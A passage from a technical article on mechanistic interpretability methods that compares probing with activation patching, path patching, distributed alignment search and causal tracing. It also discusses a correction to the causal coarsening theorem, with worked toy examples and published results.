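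Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement over noise because it keeps the network on the kind of input it was trained for, though they do not claim that results from noise are illusory. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives similar advice in a ten-step audit for patching studies, offered as a draft for other researchers to refine. Auditors confirm that the corrupted prompts are in-distribution and measurably change the behaviour, establish clean and corrupted baselines before any patching, and reproduce some of the patches. They then repeat the analysis with other measures, corruptions, random seeds and sets of prompts.

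### Restoring and breaking a behaviour

The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest and the corrupted prompt does not. *Denoising* patches an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If this restores the behaviour, the activation was sufficient to restore it. *Noising* patches an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If this breaks the behaviour, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two can give opposite answers about the same site. Suppose the behaviour occurs when a later component outputs 1, and that A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. If the component computes "A and B", noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it. If it computes "A or B", denoising A alone restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does not break it.

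| Value put in at A | "A and B", context B=0 | "A and B", context B=1 | "A or B", context B=0 | "A or B", context B=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Denoising A changes its value from 0 to 1 while B is 0, which changes the output only of the "A or B" circuit. Noising A changes its value from 1 to 0 while B is 1, which changes the output only of the "A and B" circuit. Because each method tests A with only one value of B, a researcher who only denoises would wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant to the "and" circuit, and one who only noises would wrongly conclude the same about the "or" circuit.

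Denoising can show that an activation is sufficient even when computing it required earlier components. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron received both words in the source run. Denoising the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary.

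### The patch table

We can put all possible patches at a site in a table, with donors as rows and base inputs, which supply the contexts, as columns. Each cell has one result because a network remains deterministic under a fixed intervention, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes. That result is a list of next-token probabilities for a language model and a single number for the sum network.

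| Donor at A | Base input (0,0) | Base input (0,1) | Base input (1,0) | Base input (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Two donors are in the same class if their rows match. The first two rows match and so do the last two, which gives the two causal classes from before. On the main diagonal, donor and context come from the same input, so the patch changes nothing and the cells contain the network's ordinary outputs, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The observational partition uses only these cells, and every other cell requires an intervention.

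A probe for v mixes the two causal classes, so activations in the same group can have different effects when patched in. At base input (0,0), for example, the donor (0,1) gives 0 and the donor (1,1) gives 2. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) describes the same problem with total cholesterol, which combines a type that promotes heart disease with one that may prevent it, so the effect of lowering the total depends on which type falls.

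A real table is always incomplete, and its classes hold only for the donors and contexts the researcher included. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the sentences about John and Mary, they found only one of the three heads that copy the right name. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every method.

### Matching in every context or on average

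Requiring rows to match in every context is stricter than the definition of the causal partition. P(Y | do(A=a)) is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. Two donors with matching rows have the same average, but donors with different rows can also have the same average.

Consider a network that reads two whole numbers and outputs 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Site A records whether the first number is odd, and the context records whether the second number is odd.

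| Donor at A | Second number even | Second number odd | Average, if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Swapping the donors reverses the output in every context. But if the second number is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, the output is 1 half the time with either donor, so the causal partition has one class. If the second number runs from 0 to 10, the average outputs are 5/11 and 6/11, so the partition has two classes.

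A lemma in Chalupka's thesis shows that such coincidences are rare. If we fix what the network does with every pair of donor and context and vary only how often each context occurs, the partition based on averages equals the partition based on whole rows for all context frequencies except a set of measure zero.

The proof is short. Take two donors whose rows differ, and let d_b be the difference between their probabilities of a "yes" output in context b. Their averages are equal only if

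Σ_b P(b) · d_b = 0

This is one linear equation in the frequencies P(b). With three contexts, the possible frequencies form a triangle, and unless the equation holds everywhere in the triangle, its solutions there lie on a line, which has no area. To show that it doesn't hold everywhere, Chalupka starts with equal frequencies. If the equation fails there, that is enough. If it holds, some differences must be positive and others negative, so moving a little probability from a context with a negative difference to one with a positive difference makes the sum positive. The same reasoning works for any finite number of contexts. There are only finitely many pairs of donors, and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

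The lemma covers frequencies picked at random, but researchers often pick them on purpose. If they balance a dataset so that half the second numbers are odd, they choose the one frequency at which the two donors have the same average effect. The difference is also hard to detect near that frequency. If 49 per cent of the second numbers are odd, the averages differ by 0.02, and we would need about 10,000 contexts before that gap was twice its standard error. One patched run for each donor in the same context would show the difference. Keeping the result of each cell and comparing rows is therefore better than storing only each donor's average effect.

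### Clustering donors by their effects

In a language model, no two rows match exactly, so researchers need a method for grouping similar ones. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, propose an algorithm that takes pairs of an intervention and its outcome. They don't discuss neural network activations, but the algorithm carries over if the interventions are donors and the outcomes are the network's outputs:

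1. Put each donor into a context and record the output.
2. Estimate the probability of every recorded output for each donor, so that each donor has a list of probabilities.
3. Cluster the donors by these lists, with more clusters than seem necessary.
4. Count how often each type of output follows each cluster, and merge clusters with similar counts.
5. Train a classifier to predict an activation's cluster, so that it can sort new activations.

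The classifier in the last step is a probe whose labels record the effects of interventions. The algorithm also clusters the outputs, putting two in the same group if they are about equally likely after every intervention.

Chalupka and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated neuroscience experiment with 10,000 images. A horizontal bar in an image made a population of neurons fire in a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made it fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. A second population was rhythmic half the time, whatever the image showed. The algorithm clustered the recordings by their causes and recovered the four types of image and the four types of response. Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each true class in two, because of the second population's irrelevant rhythm.

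Each donor in that simulation needed only one outcome because the estimate in step 2 also uses outcomes from similar donors. This works only if similar donors have similar effects. In a neural network, we can avoid this assumption by running every donor in every context. With N donors and M contexts, each site then requires N source runs, M base runs and N × M patched runs. For 1,000 donors and 100 contexts, that is 1,100 ordinary runs and 100,000 patched runs. A sweep over 30 layers and 10 positions would reuse the ordinary runs but need 30 million patched runs. Each patched run can start from the patched layer, since nothing before it changes. For large models, Heimersheim and Nanda also mention attribution patching, a fast approximation.

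### Interchange interventions

Clustering groups activations but doesn't describe what they represent. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) start with a description, in the form of a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, and test it. They match each of the algorithm's variables to a site in the network, then perform an *interchange intervention*, making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network and comparing the results.

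Their example is a network that adds three digits, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that a site L1 holds x + y, and the network adds z later. If the base input is (1,2,3) and the donor activation comes from (4,5,6), the algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis requires the network's output to match the prediction for every pair of inputs, which for three digits makes 1,000 × 1,000 patches. If they all match, the 1,000 donors fall into exactly 19 classes, one for each possible value of x + y from 0 to 18.

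A probe at L1 might also predict z, since the activation can correlate with z. Under the interchange test, that information has no causal role, because the predicted output never depends on the donor's z. But the test does not determine how L1 stores the sum. A network that kept x and y separately at L1 and added them in a later layer would produce the same patch table.

The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" and notes that finding matching sites can take a lot of computation, because there are often many candidates to test.

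### Distributed alignment search

The variable may also not correspond to any particular set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
O = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

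The output is "true" if O is above zero, which happens only for the input (1,1), where O is 0.08. The natural algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, then combines them. Suppose the base input is (0,1) and the source input is (1,1). Swapping in the source's value of x₁ should make the answer "true". But if we copy h₁ from the source run, O is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays "false".

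The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of x₁ and x₂. Rotating the pair (h₁,h₂) back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we copy the first coordinate from the source run and rotate the pair forward again, we get h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. O is then 0.08, and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The second coordinate still comes from the base run, so it belongs to the context even though it is stored at the patched site.

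*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the rotation by gradient descent. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between runs, and adjusts the rotation until the patched outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher must choose how many coordinates each variable gets, which usually means trying several sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this trial and error with a mask that has a learned value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate.

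*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that has no influence on the behaviour. In the sum network, the copy of v at site A belongs in that leftover subspace. Two activations that differ only in the leftover subspace are in the same causal class, so we can find the classes by finding the subspace that does influence the behaviour, without filling in the whole table. But the search can settle on a subspace that the network does not normally use, which is one way patching gives the wrong classes.

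Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to two tasks and reached an IIA of 100 per cent on both. In the first, a network received four items w, x, y and z and had to decide whether "w equals x" has the same truth value as "y equals z". DAS found separate subspaces for the two equalities, and neither could be broken down into representations of the individual items. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved as if it stored whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", but closer inspection showed that it stored the identities of both words rather than the entailment relation itself. The perfect score showed which donors have the same effect in both tasks, but it identified what the network had stored only in the first.

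## Confounding through the residual stream and other positions

The input text affects a network's output in two ways. It determines the activation at the site a researcher is studying, and it also determines everything that reaches the output without passing through that site. With A for the site and B for the rest, the causal graph has two branches:

- input → A → output
- input → B → output

The input is therefore a confounder, like the atmospheric pressure in the barometer example. Patching A removes the arrow from the input to A but leaves the arrow from the input to B. In the theory of Chalupka and colleagues, the confounders are hidden variables. In a network, the researcher has the text and can record every activation, so no variable is hidden, but recording B is not enough to correct for the confounding.

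The contents of B depend on the choice of A. If A is the output of one MLP or attention head, the residual stream at the same position bypasses it. If A is the whole residual stream at one position, nothing at that position bypasses it, but other positions may hold the same information.

### The residual connection

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, work with a small network in which each of two components adds its output to whatever it has read. If we call the components f and g, then

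h = x + f(x)
Y = h + g(h)

Suppose f doubles its input and g squares it. When x is 1, f outputs 2, h is 3, and Y is 3 + 9 = 12. When x is 0, f, h and Y are all 0. Someone who observes that f has output 2 can conclude that x is 1 and Y is 12. But if we patch that 2 into a run on x = 0, h is 0 + 2 = 2 and Y is 2 + 4 = 6. The patch moves Y only halfway from 0 to 12 because the residual connection still carries x = 0 around f.

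*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) measured this route by patching activations at the last token between runs whose final three tokens differed only in the last one. Patching the output of one attention layer recovered part of the difference between the runs, and also patching the other attention layer recovered no more. Patching the residual connection alone recovered 0.469 of the difference. Together, that attention layer and the residual connection accounted for all of it.

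The residual stream can also make probe results misleading. A component's output often reflects much of its input, so a probe on that output may detect a property that later layers take from the residual stream instead.

### Attention to other positions

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this to find out in which layers the information needed for a factual answer moves. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model predicts "Apple" from the last position, "by", so that position has to get its information about the subject from earlier ones. They stopped the last position from reading a given position by setting the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They did this in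 nine layers at a time in a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, and in five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which state the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. The information about the relation arrived in earlier layers.

A researcher can also trace how information moves through the network by patching one position at one layer at a time. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains how to read the results when two prompts differ in a single token. If patching that token at layer 20, for example, still changes the answer, later positions either have not yet received the information or will get it directly from there. If patching the last position at layer 20 changes the answer completely, the information has already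 reached that position.

The effect of a patch therefore depends on its layer as well as its position. If a researcher patches the subject's token after attention has copied its information to the last position, the copy from the base text remains there as part of the context.

### Readable after the last reading

Information often remains in the residual stream at a position after the last attention head has read it there. A probe can still detect it, but a patch at that position no longer changes the answer.

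This is clearest after the final layer, where no attention remains to carry information between positions. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the state at the last position, so patching any earlier position there has no effect on that prediction. The causal partition at those positions therefore has only one class, while the observational partition may have thousands.

Information kept at an early position can also help predict the next word there. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the state at "Tower" after the final layer affects the prediction of "is" but not of "Paris". Probing and patching results may therefore differ simply because they concern different outputs.

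Geva and colleagues also measured how much information about a subject a model makes available at the subject's last token. At each layer, they converted the state there into token probabilities, using the network's final output step, and took the 50 most likely tokens. After removing common words, they measured the proportion of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Answering a question about one of these attributes doesn't require the others, but a probe could test for any of them.

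### Full cuts

The two partitions are the same when the patch covers a *full cut*, which is a set of sites through which every path from input to output passes. The residual stream after a layer, taken at all positions, is a full cut if no later layer reads the input tokens again.

Let C be a full cut and c an activation of the whole cut that some text produces. The remaining layers compute the output from c alone, so Y = F(c), where F is the same function in an ordinary run and a patched one. Therefore

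P(Y = F(c) | C = c) = 1
P(Y = F(c) | do(C = c)) = 1

The probabilities are equal for every activation that occurs, so the two partitions of those activations are the same. In the formulas that sum over b, B is empty.

In the sum network, site A stores (u,v), site B stores v, and the output is Y = 2u + v. The two sites together are a full cut. Inputs can produce four activations of this cut, which give the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 whether we observe them or patch them in, so both partitions have four classes. If we patch (0,1) into A and 0 into B, the network outputs 0, but no input produces this combination, so it has no observational class. The result therefore covers only activations that occur.

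The state at the last position after the final layer is a full cut by itself, because the prediction depends on nothing else. A single site can also be a full cut for a particular pair of prompts. If the prompts differ in only one token, that token's embedding carries the whole difference between them, so patching it restores the other prompt's prediction perfectly, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* notes.

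The partitions can also coincide without a full cut. If A stored only u, observing u = 1 and patching in u = 1 would both give Y = 2 with probability 0.7 and Y = 3 with probability 0.3. This is because the bits u and v are independent, so u is no evidence about what B holds.

A full cut, which replaces every position at one layer, reveals little about where a computation happens because it reproduces the source run's output. To find out which position or component matters, researchers have to patch only part of the layer. The rest of the layer is then context that can make the predictive and causal partitions differ.

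### Why adjustment cannot replace patching

Scientists who can't run an experiment often adjust for a confounder, for example by comparing smokers with non-smokers of the same age and then averaging the differences over the ages in the population. The formula for P(Y | do(A=a)) in the first section has the same form, with B in place of age. Researchers can record B on every run, so it might seem that they could use the formula without patching.

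For the activation (0,1) in the sum network, the formula is

P(Y | do(A=(0,1))) = 0.7 · P(Y | A=(0,1), v=0) + 0.3 · P(Y | A=(0,1), v=1)

Ordinary runs give the last probability, since Y is always 1 when the input is (0,1). But P(Y | A=(0,1), v=0) describes inputs for which A holds v=1 while v is 0, and no such inputs exist, so more data wouldn't help. Similarly, if a hospital gave a drug to all its severe cases and none of its mild ones, its records couldn't show how a severe case does without the drug.

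Fitting a regression would only hide the problem. Suppose we fit

Y = 2u + α · (v at A) + β · (v at B)

to any number of ordinary runs. Both copies of v are always equal, so the data require only that α + β = 1. The true values are α = 0 and β = 1, but α = 1 and β = 0 fit equally well. If we put (0,1) into A on a run with v = 0, the true values predict an output of 0 and the others predict 1. The choice between them would come from the fitting method, not from the data.

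The example about bars in images has the same gap. The first coin lands heads exactly when the image has a vertical bar, so heads never occurs with an image that lacks one. Even someone who could see the coins could not adjust for them.

The problem is much worse in language models, because each activation is nearly unique to its text and so occurs with only one context. With 1,000 texts, there are a million possible pairs of donor and context, but ordinary runs include only the 1,000 in which both come from the same text. A researcher could adjust for something coarser, such as topic, but other differences between texts on the same topic would still confound the result.

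Patching produces the missing case by running the base input (0,0) with an activation from the donor (0,1). No ordinary run combines the two, but the patch table has an entry for them.

### A probe and a patch on the same rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probing and patching at the same sites in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The models completed rhyming couplets. Given the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Ma and Rui asked whether a model has chosen its rhyme by the end of the first line, and whether it uses the choice stored there. They studied the last word of the first line, "fright", and the newline token that follows it.

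For the probes, they generated 1,200 couplets with another language model, removed most of each second line and let the models complete it. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model itself wrote, an output label, and tested them on the other 200. As a control, they trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in ordinary text. These probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies when predicting eight tokens ahead, the average distance from the newline to the rhyming word.

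The probes at the newline did much better on couplets. Ma and Rui measured how far they outperformed probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. In the other two families, it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest.

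They patched between five pairs of first lines that differed in the rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". For each pair, they ran the model on one line, replaced its activations at one position with those from the other line, and sampled 20 completions. They counted how many rhymed with the other line's rhyme word. After one successful patch, the model completed the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the results of patching all layers at a position for four of the models.

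| Model | Rhymes with donor after patching the rhyme word | Rhymes with donor after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. In the other 13 models, patching the activation there produced the donor's rhyme at most 7 per cent of the time, including in large models where a probe could decode the rhyme from that position. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe at the newline sorts activations by rhyme, but sorting them by their effect on the rhyme puts nearly all of them in one class.

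The sum network shows how this can happen. The rhyme corresponds to v, the newline to site A and the rhyme word's position to site B. Attention copies the rhyme to the newline, but the model takes it from the rhyme word itself when writing the second line. Ma and Rui call this possibility passive attention accumulation and raise it as an objection to their own probing result before it is tested with patching.

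In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, the information changes position partway through the network. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect at the rhyme word was strong in early layers and dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect at the newline rose at the same point and peaked at layer 33, where 63 per cent of completions took the donor's rhyme. Probes at the rhyme word were also most accurate in early layers and declined later, so the information did not simply stay there.

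Two controls suggest that the patches transferred the rhyme rather than disrupting the model. When Ma and Rui substituted zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather at the rhyme word, the donor's rhyme almost never appeared. They also repeated the experiment by adding the average difference between activations for two rhymes, and again only Gemma-3-27B responded at the newline.

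These estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines. The 95 per cent interval for the 63 per cent figure runs from 48 to 78, and individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90. The near-zero results at the newline apply only when the rhyme word was still in place. A model that used the newline only when the rhyme word was missing would give the same results.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of a site, so it cannot show which route the effect takes. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two networks with components A, B and C. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens that effect. Patching the components one at a time can't distinguish the two networks.

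*Path patching* changes a component's output for some of the components that read it and leaves it unchanged for the rest. In the network with f and g, we patched f's output of 2 into a run on x = 0, and Y rose from 0 to 6. There are two routes from f to the output:

- **Direct route:** the final sum receives the patched 2, but g still reads 0. Y is 2 + 0 = 2.
- **Route through g:** g reads the patched 2, but the final sum still receives 0 from f. Y is 0 + 4 = 4.

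The direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 4. They add up to the full effect of 6 because the last step of this network is a sum. In a language model the routes can interact, for example when a later layer takes input from both.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about John and Mary, where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. They first patched the route from each attention head to the output, without letting the change pass through any other head. Three heads stood out for directly raising the score of "Mary" over "John", and these heads copy names from earlier in the sentence.

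Next, Wang and colleagues patched paths into the copying heads' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to, and found four more heads that affect them. When they patched all four, the copying heads attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". These four heads change the answer by changing which positions the copying heads attend to. When researchers remove the copying heads, heads outside the main circuit can take over.

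Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any set of paths. Their procedure gives each path its own copy of the input, so the network with f and g becomes

Y = g(f(x₃) + x₂) + f(x₁) + x₀

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Changing only x₃ tests the path through f and then g, and changing only x₁ tests the direct path from f. The number of paths doubles with every component, so a stack of 24 components has 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, before counting separate heads and positions. A researcher therefore proposes a small set of paths that might be important, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures how much the output changes. The score is 100 per cent if the output doesn't change, and 0 if it changes as much as when every path under study gets the different input.

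Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on induction heads, which predict that a sequence will repeat. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head finds the earlier "N" and copies what followed it, "athan". The network had two attention layers and no MLPs, with the induction heads in the second layer. The simplest hypothesis, that the heads get the token they copy straight from its embedding through the residual connection, explained 64.1 per cent of the effect. Including paths through first-layer heads that read the same token raised this to 86.2 per cent. The remaining 13.8 per cent involved information from other tokens. An ordinary patch of the induction heads would have measured all these routes together.

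Ma and Rui used path patching to find out how the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B. They started with the heads that attend most strongly from the newline to the rhyme word, and tested them in two stages:

1. Run the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activation replaced by the donor's, and save what each chosen head then writes at the newline.
2. Run the original prompt unchanged, but substitute the saved outputs of those heads at the newline.

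In the second stage the rhyme word keeps its original activation, so the donor's rhyme can reach the second line only through the chosen heads. With five heads, from layers 28 and 30, 57 per cent of completions took the donor's rhyme. That is 90 per cent of the rate achieved by replacing the newline's whole residual stream at the best layer. Sets of randomly chosen heads did not transfer the donor's rhyme, and neither did MLPs at the newline. Adding more heads didn't help, and with 15 heads the figure fell to 32 per cent.

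### Causal tracing since 2022

Researchers were trying to separate routes before path patching was named. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores one clean activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token at layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points.

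To find out which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs or attention over ten consecutive layers. The largest effect at the subject's last token was 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. In a *frozen-path control*, they then restored the clean residual stream at one layer but made the later MLPs at that token produce the same outputs as in the noisy run. This eliminated the effect of restoring the lowest layers but hardly changed the effect of restoring higher ones. Early states therefore act through the MLPs, whose contribution is already in the stream by the higher layers. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact while the network processes the subject's last token.

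Later work supports part of this account. Geva and colleagues also found that MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, but mainly in the early layers, and that attention heads in upper layers typically extract the answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes causal tracing in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The effect was again strongest in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, but it was more spread out.

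In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in 17 models. They confirmed the role of early MLPs in the GPT and LLaMA families, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, restoring the earliest attention layers had a larger effect than restoring the MLPs. However, freezing those attention layers in their noisy state barely reduced the effect of restoring the residual stream.

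*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had reported the same combination in GPT-J and inferred that attention was not important for recall at the subject's last token. Choe and colleagues concluded instead that freezing had not fully suppressed attention. They then zeroed the outputs of attention or MLPs five layers at a time and found that early attention did contribute more in the Qwen-based models.

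The two kinds of test may disagree because of noise left in the context. When a researcher restores only the subject's last token, the subject's other tokens remain noisy. Attention then has little clean information to move from them, so freezing it has little effect, even if it would move useful information in an ordinary run. If so, a frozen-path control can underestimate a route's importance when the information it carries is already corrupted in the patched run.

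The layer that causal tracing identifies also depends on the wording of the prompt. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the answer was always "Paris", but the traced layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

Meng and colleagues supported their conclusion by changing the weights of one MLP in the middle layers, which replaced the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not by itself show that the chosen component was necessary or the best place to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* cites a 2023 finding that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies. The residual stream may partly explain this, because an MLP at the subject's last token can add a new fact to the stream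 at any layer before attention reads that position, whether or not the network normally recalls the fact there.

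## The causal coarsening theorem

Ordinary runs can't show which activations have the same effect on the output, but they may still narrow the search. The *causal coarsening theorem* concerns a cause and an outcome that share a hidden influence. Apart from exceptional cases, values of the cause that give the same prediction of the outcome also have the same effect on it. The causal partition is then a coarsening of the observational one, so a researcher could group the values by what they predict and experiment on only one member of each group.

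Chalupka and colleagues published the first version of the theorem, which was about images and a behaviour that the images influence. It contained an error, and the corrected version holds under narrower conditions.

### The generative model

The theorem has three variables: an image I, a behaviour T, and a hidden variable H that stands for everything that influences both. In a neural network, I corresponds to the activation at a site and T to the output. H is whatever in the input affects the output by other routes as well as determining the activation. The probability of any combination is

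P(T,H,I) = P(T|H,I) · P(I|H) · P(H)

The formula describes, from right to left, how a case comes about. The hidden variable takes a value, that value makes some images more likely than others, and the image and the hidden value determine how likely the behaviour is. Each variable has finitely many values, and T is 0 or 1. T must not influence I, which is true in a network because a later layer can't change an earlier activation in the same run.

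In the two-coin example, the first coin is the hidden influence and controls the vertical bar. Only the horizontal bar affects the behaviour through the image. Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables* gives probabilities for this example, which the table restates as fractions.

| Image | First coin | P(T=1) when one observes the image | P(T=1) when one paints it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | tails | 0 | 1/6 |
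| Vertical bar only | heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | tails | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | heads | 1 | 5/6 |

Painting an image doesn't change the first coin, so the last column averages over heads and tails. Without a horizontal bar, for example, the behaviour has probability 0 after tails and 1/3 after heads, which averages to 1/6. Merging the first two rows, and likewise the last two, turns the four observational classes into the two causal ones.

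When the theorem's conclusion holds, the causal class (here, whether there is a horizontal bar) and the spurious correlate (whether there is a vertical bar) together identify an observational class. Chalupka and colleagues prove that this pair contains all the information in the image that helps predict T, and that no other variable that predicts T equally well has lower entropy. In the example the pair has an entropy of 2 bits, one for each bar.

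The theorem relates the observational and causal classes, not the probabilities attached to them. Suppose an image can only be all black or all white, and a hidden variable influences both the image and the behaviour T. Chalupka points out that the observational and causal partitions will generally be the same, with black in one class and white in the other, even though P(T | black) and P(T | do(black)) differ. A probe could therefore sort activations into the right causal classes and still get the size of their effects wrong.

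### What was wrong with the first version

In the first version of the theorem, almost all models with a given observational partition (all except a set of measure zero) have a causal partition that coarsens it. Chalupka later thanked Jiji Zhang for pointing out an error in an earlier version, but did not describe the error. Counting equations reveals a problem with the first version that is serious enough to explain the change.

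Suppose H is a fair coin and there are three images, i, j and k, with these probabilities:

| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| P(i given the coin) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| P(j given the coin) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P(k given the coin) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Someone who observes i can infer that the coin landed heads with probability 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. Image j is equally likely after heads and tails, so it reveals nothing about the coin. Let x₀ and x₁ be the probabilities of the behaviour when the image is i and the coin is tails or heads, and let y₀ and y₁ be the same for j. The two images share an observational class if

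0.2x₀ + 0.8x₁ = 0.5y₀ + 0.5y₁

and a causal class if

0.5x₀ + 0.5x₁ = 0.5y₀ + 0.5y₁

Fixing an observational partition that puts i and j in the same class imposes the first equation, which confines x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁ to a three-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional cube they would otherwise fill. Within that slice, the second equation holds only where x₀ = x₁, a two-dimensional subset with zero volume.

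Almost every model in the slice therefore gives i and j different effects. With x₀ = 0, x₁ = 0.5 and y₀ = y₁ = 0.4, the behaviour has probability 0.4 given either image, but painting i makes its probability 0.25 and painting j makes it 0.4. Such models are the normal case whenever the fixed partition has a class with more than one image and those images differ in what they reveal about H, although the first version claimed that they have measure zero.

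The same calculation shows where the original proof fails. Chalupka and colleagues first showed that, with no partition fixed, violations have measure zero among all models, because a violation requires P(T|i) = P(T|j) and most models don't satisfy that equation. They then limited the models to those with a given observational partition and reused the argument. But if that partition puts i and j in the same class, every remaining model satisfies the equation, so the argument no longer shows that violations have measure zero.

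The simpler result is correct but of little use. In almost all models, every image has its own observed probability, so each observational class contains a single image. Every partition of the images is a coarsening of the partition into single images, and a researcher who tested one member of each class would have to test every image.

### The corrected statement

The corrected theorem fixes two other partitions. One is the causal partition. The other is the *confounding partition*, which puts two images together if every hidden state makes them equally likely:

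i ~ j if and only if P(i|h) = P(j|h) for every h

By Bayes' rule, two images in the same confounding class give the same evidence about the hidden state. In the table above, i, j and k are each in a different confounding class. In the bar example, all images that contain only a vertical bar are in the same class, because the coins make them equally likely.

By the theorem, among all models with a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, those whose causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational partition form a set of measure zero. The formal statement in Chalupka's thesis has the wrong subscript on the confounding partition, P(T|I) instead of P(I|H), but the definition and the proof use the right one.

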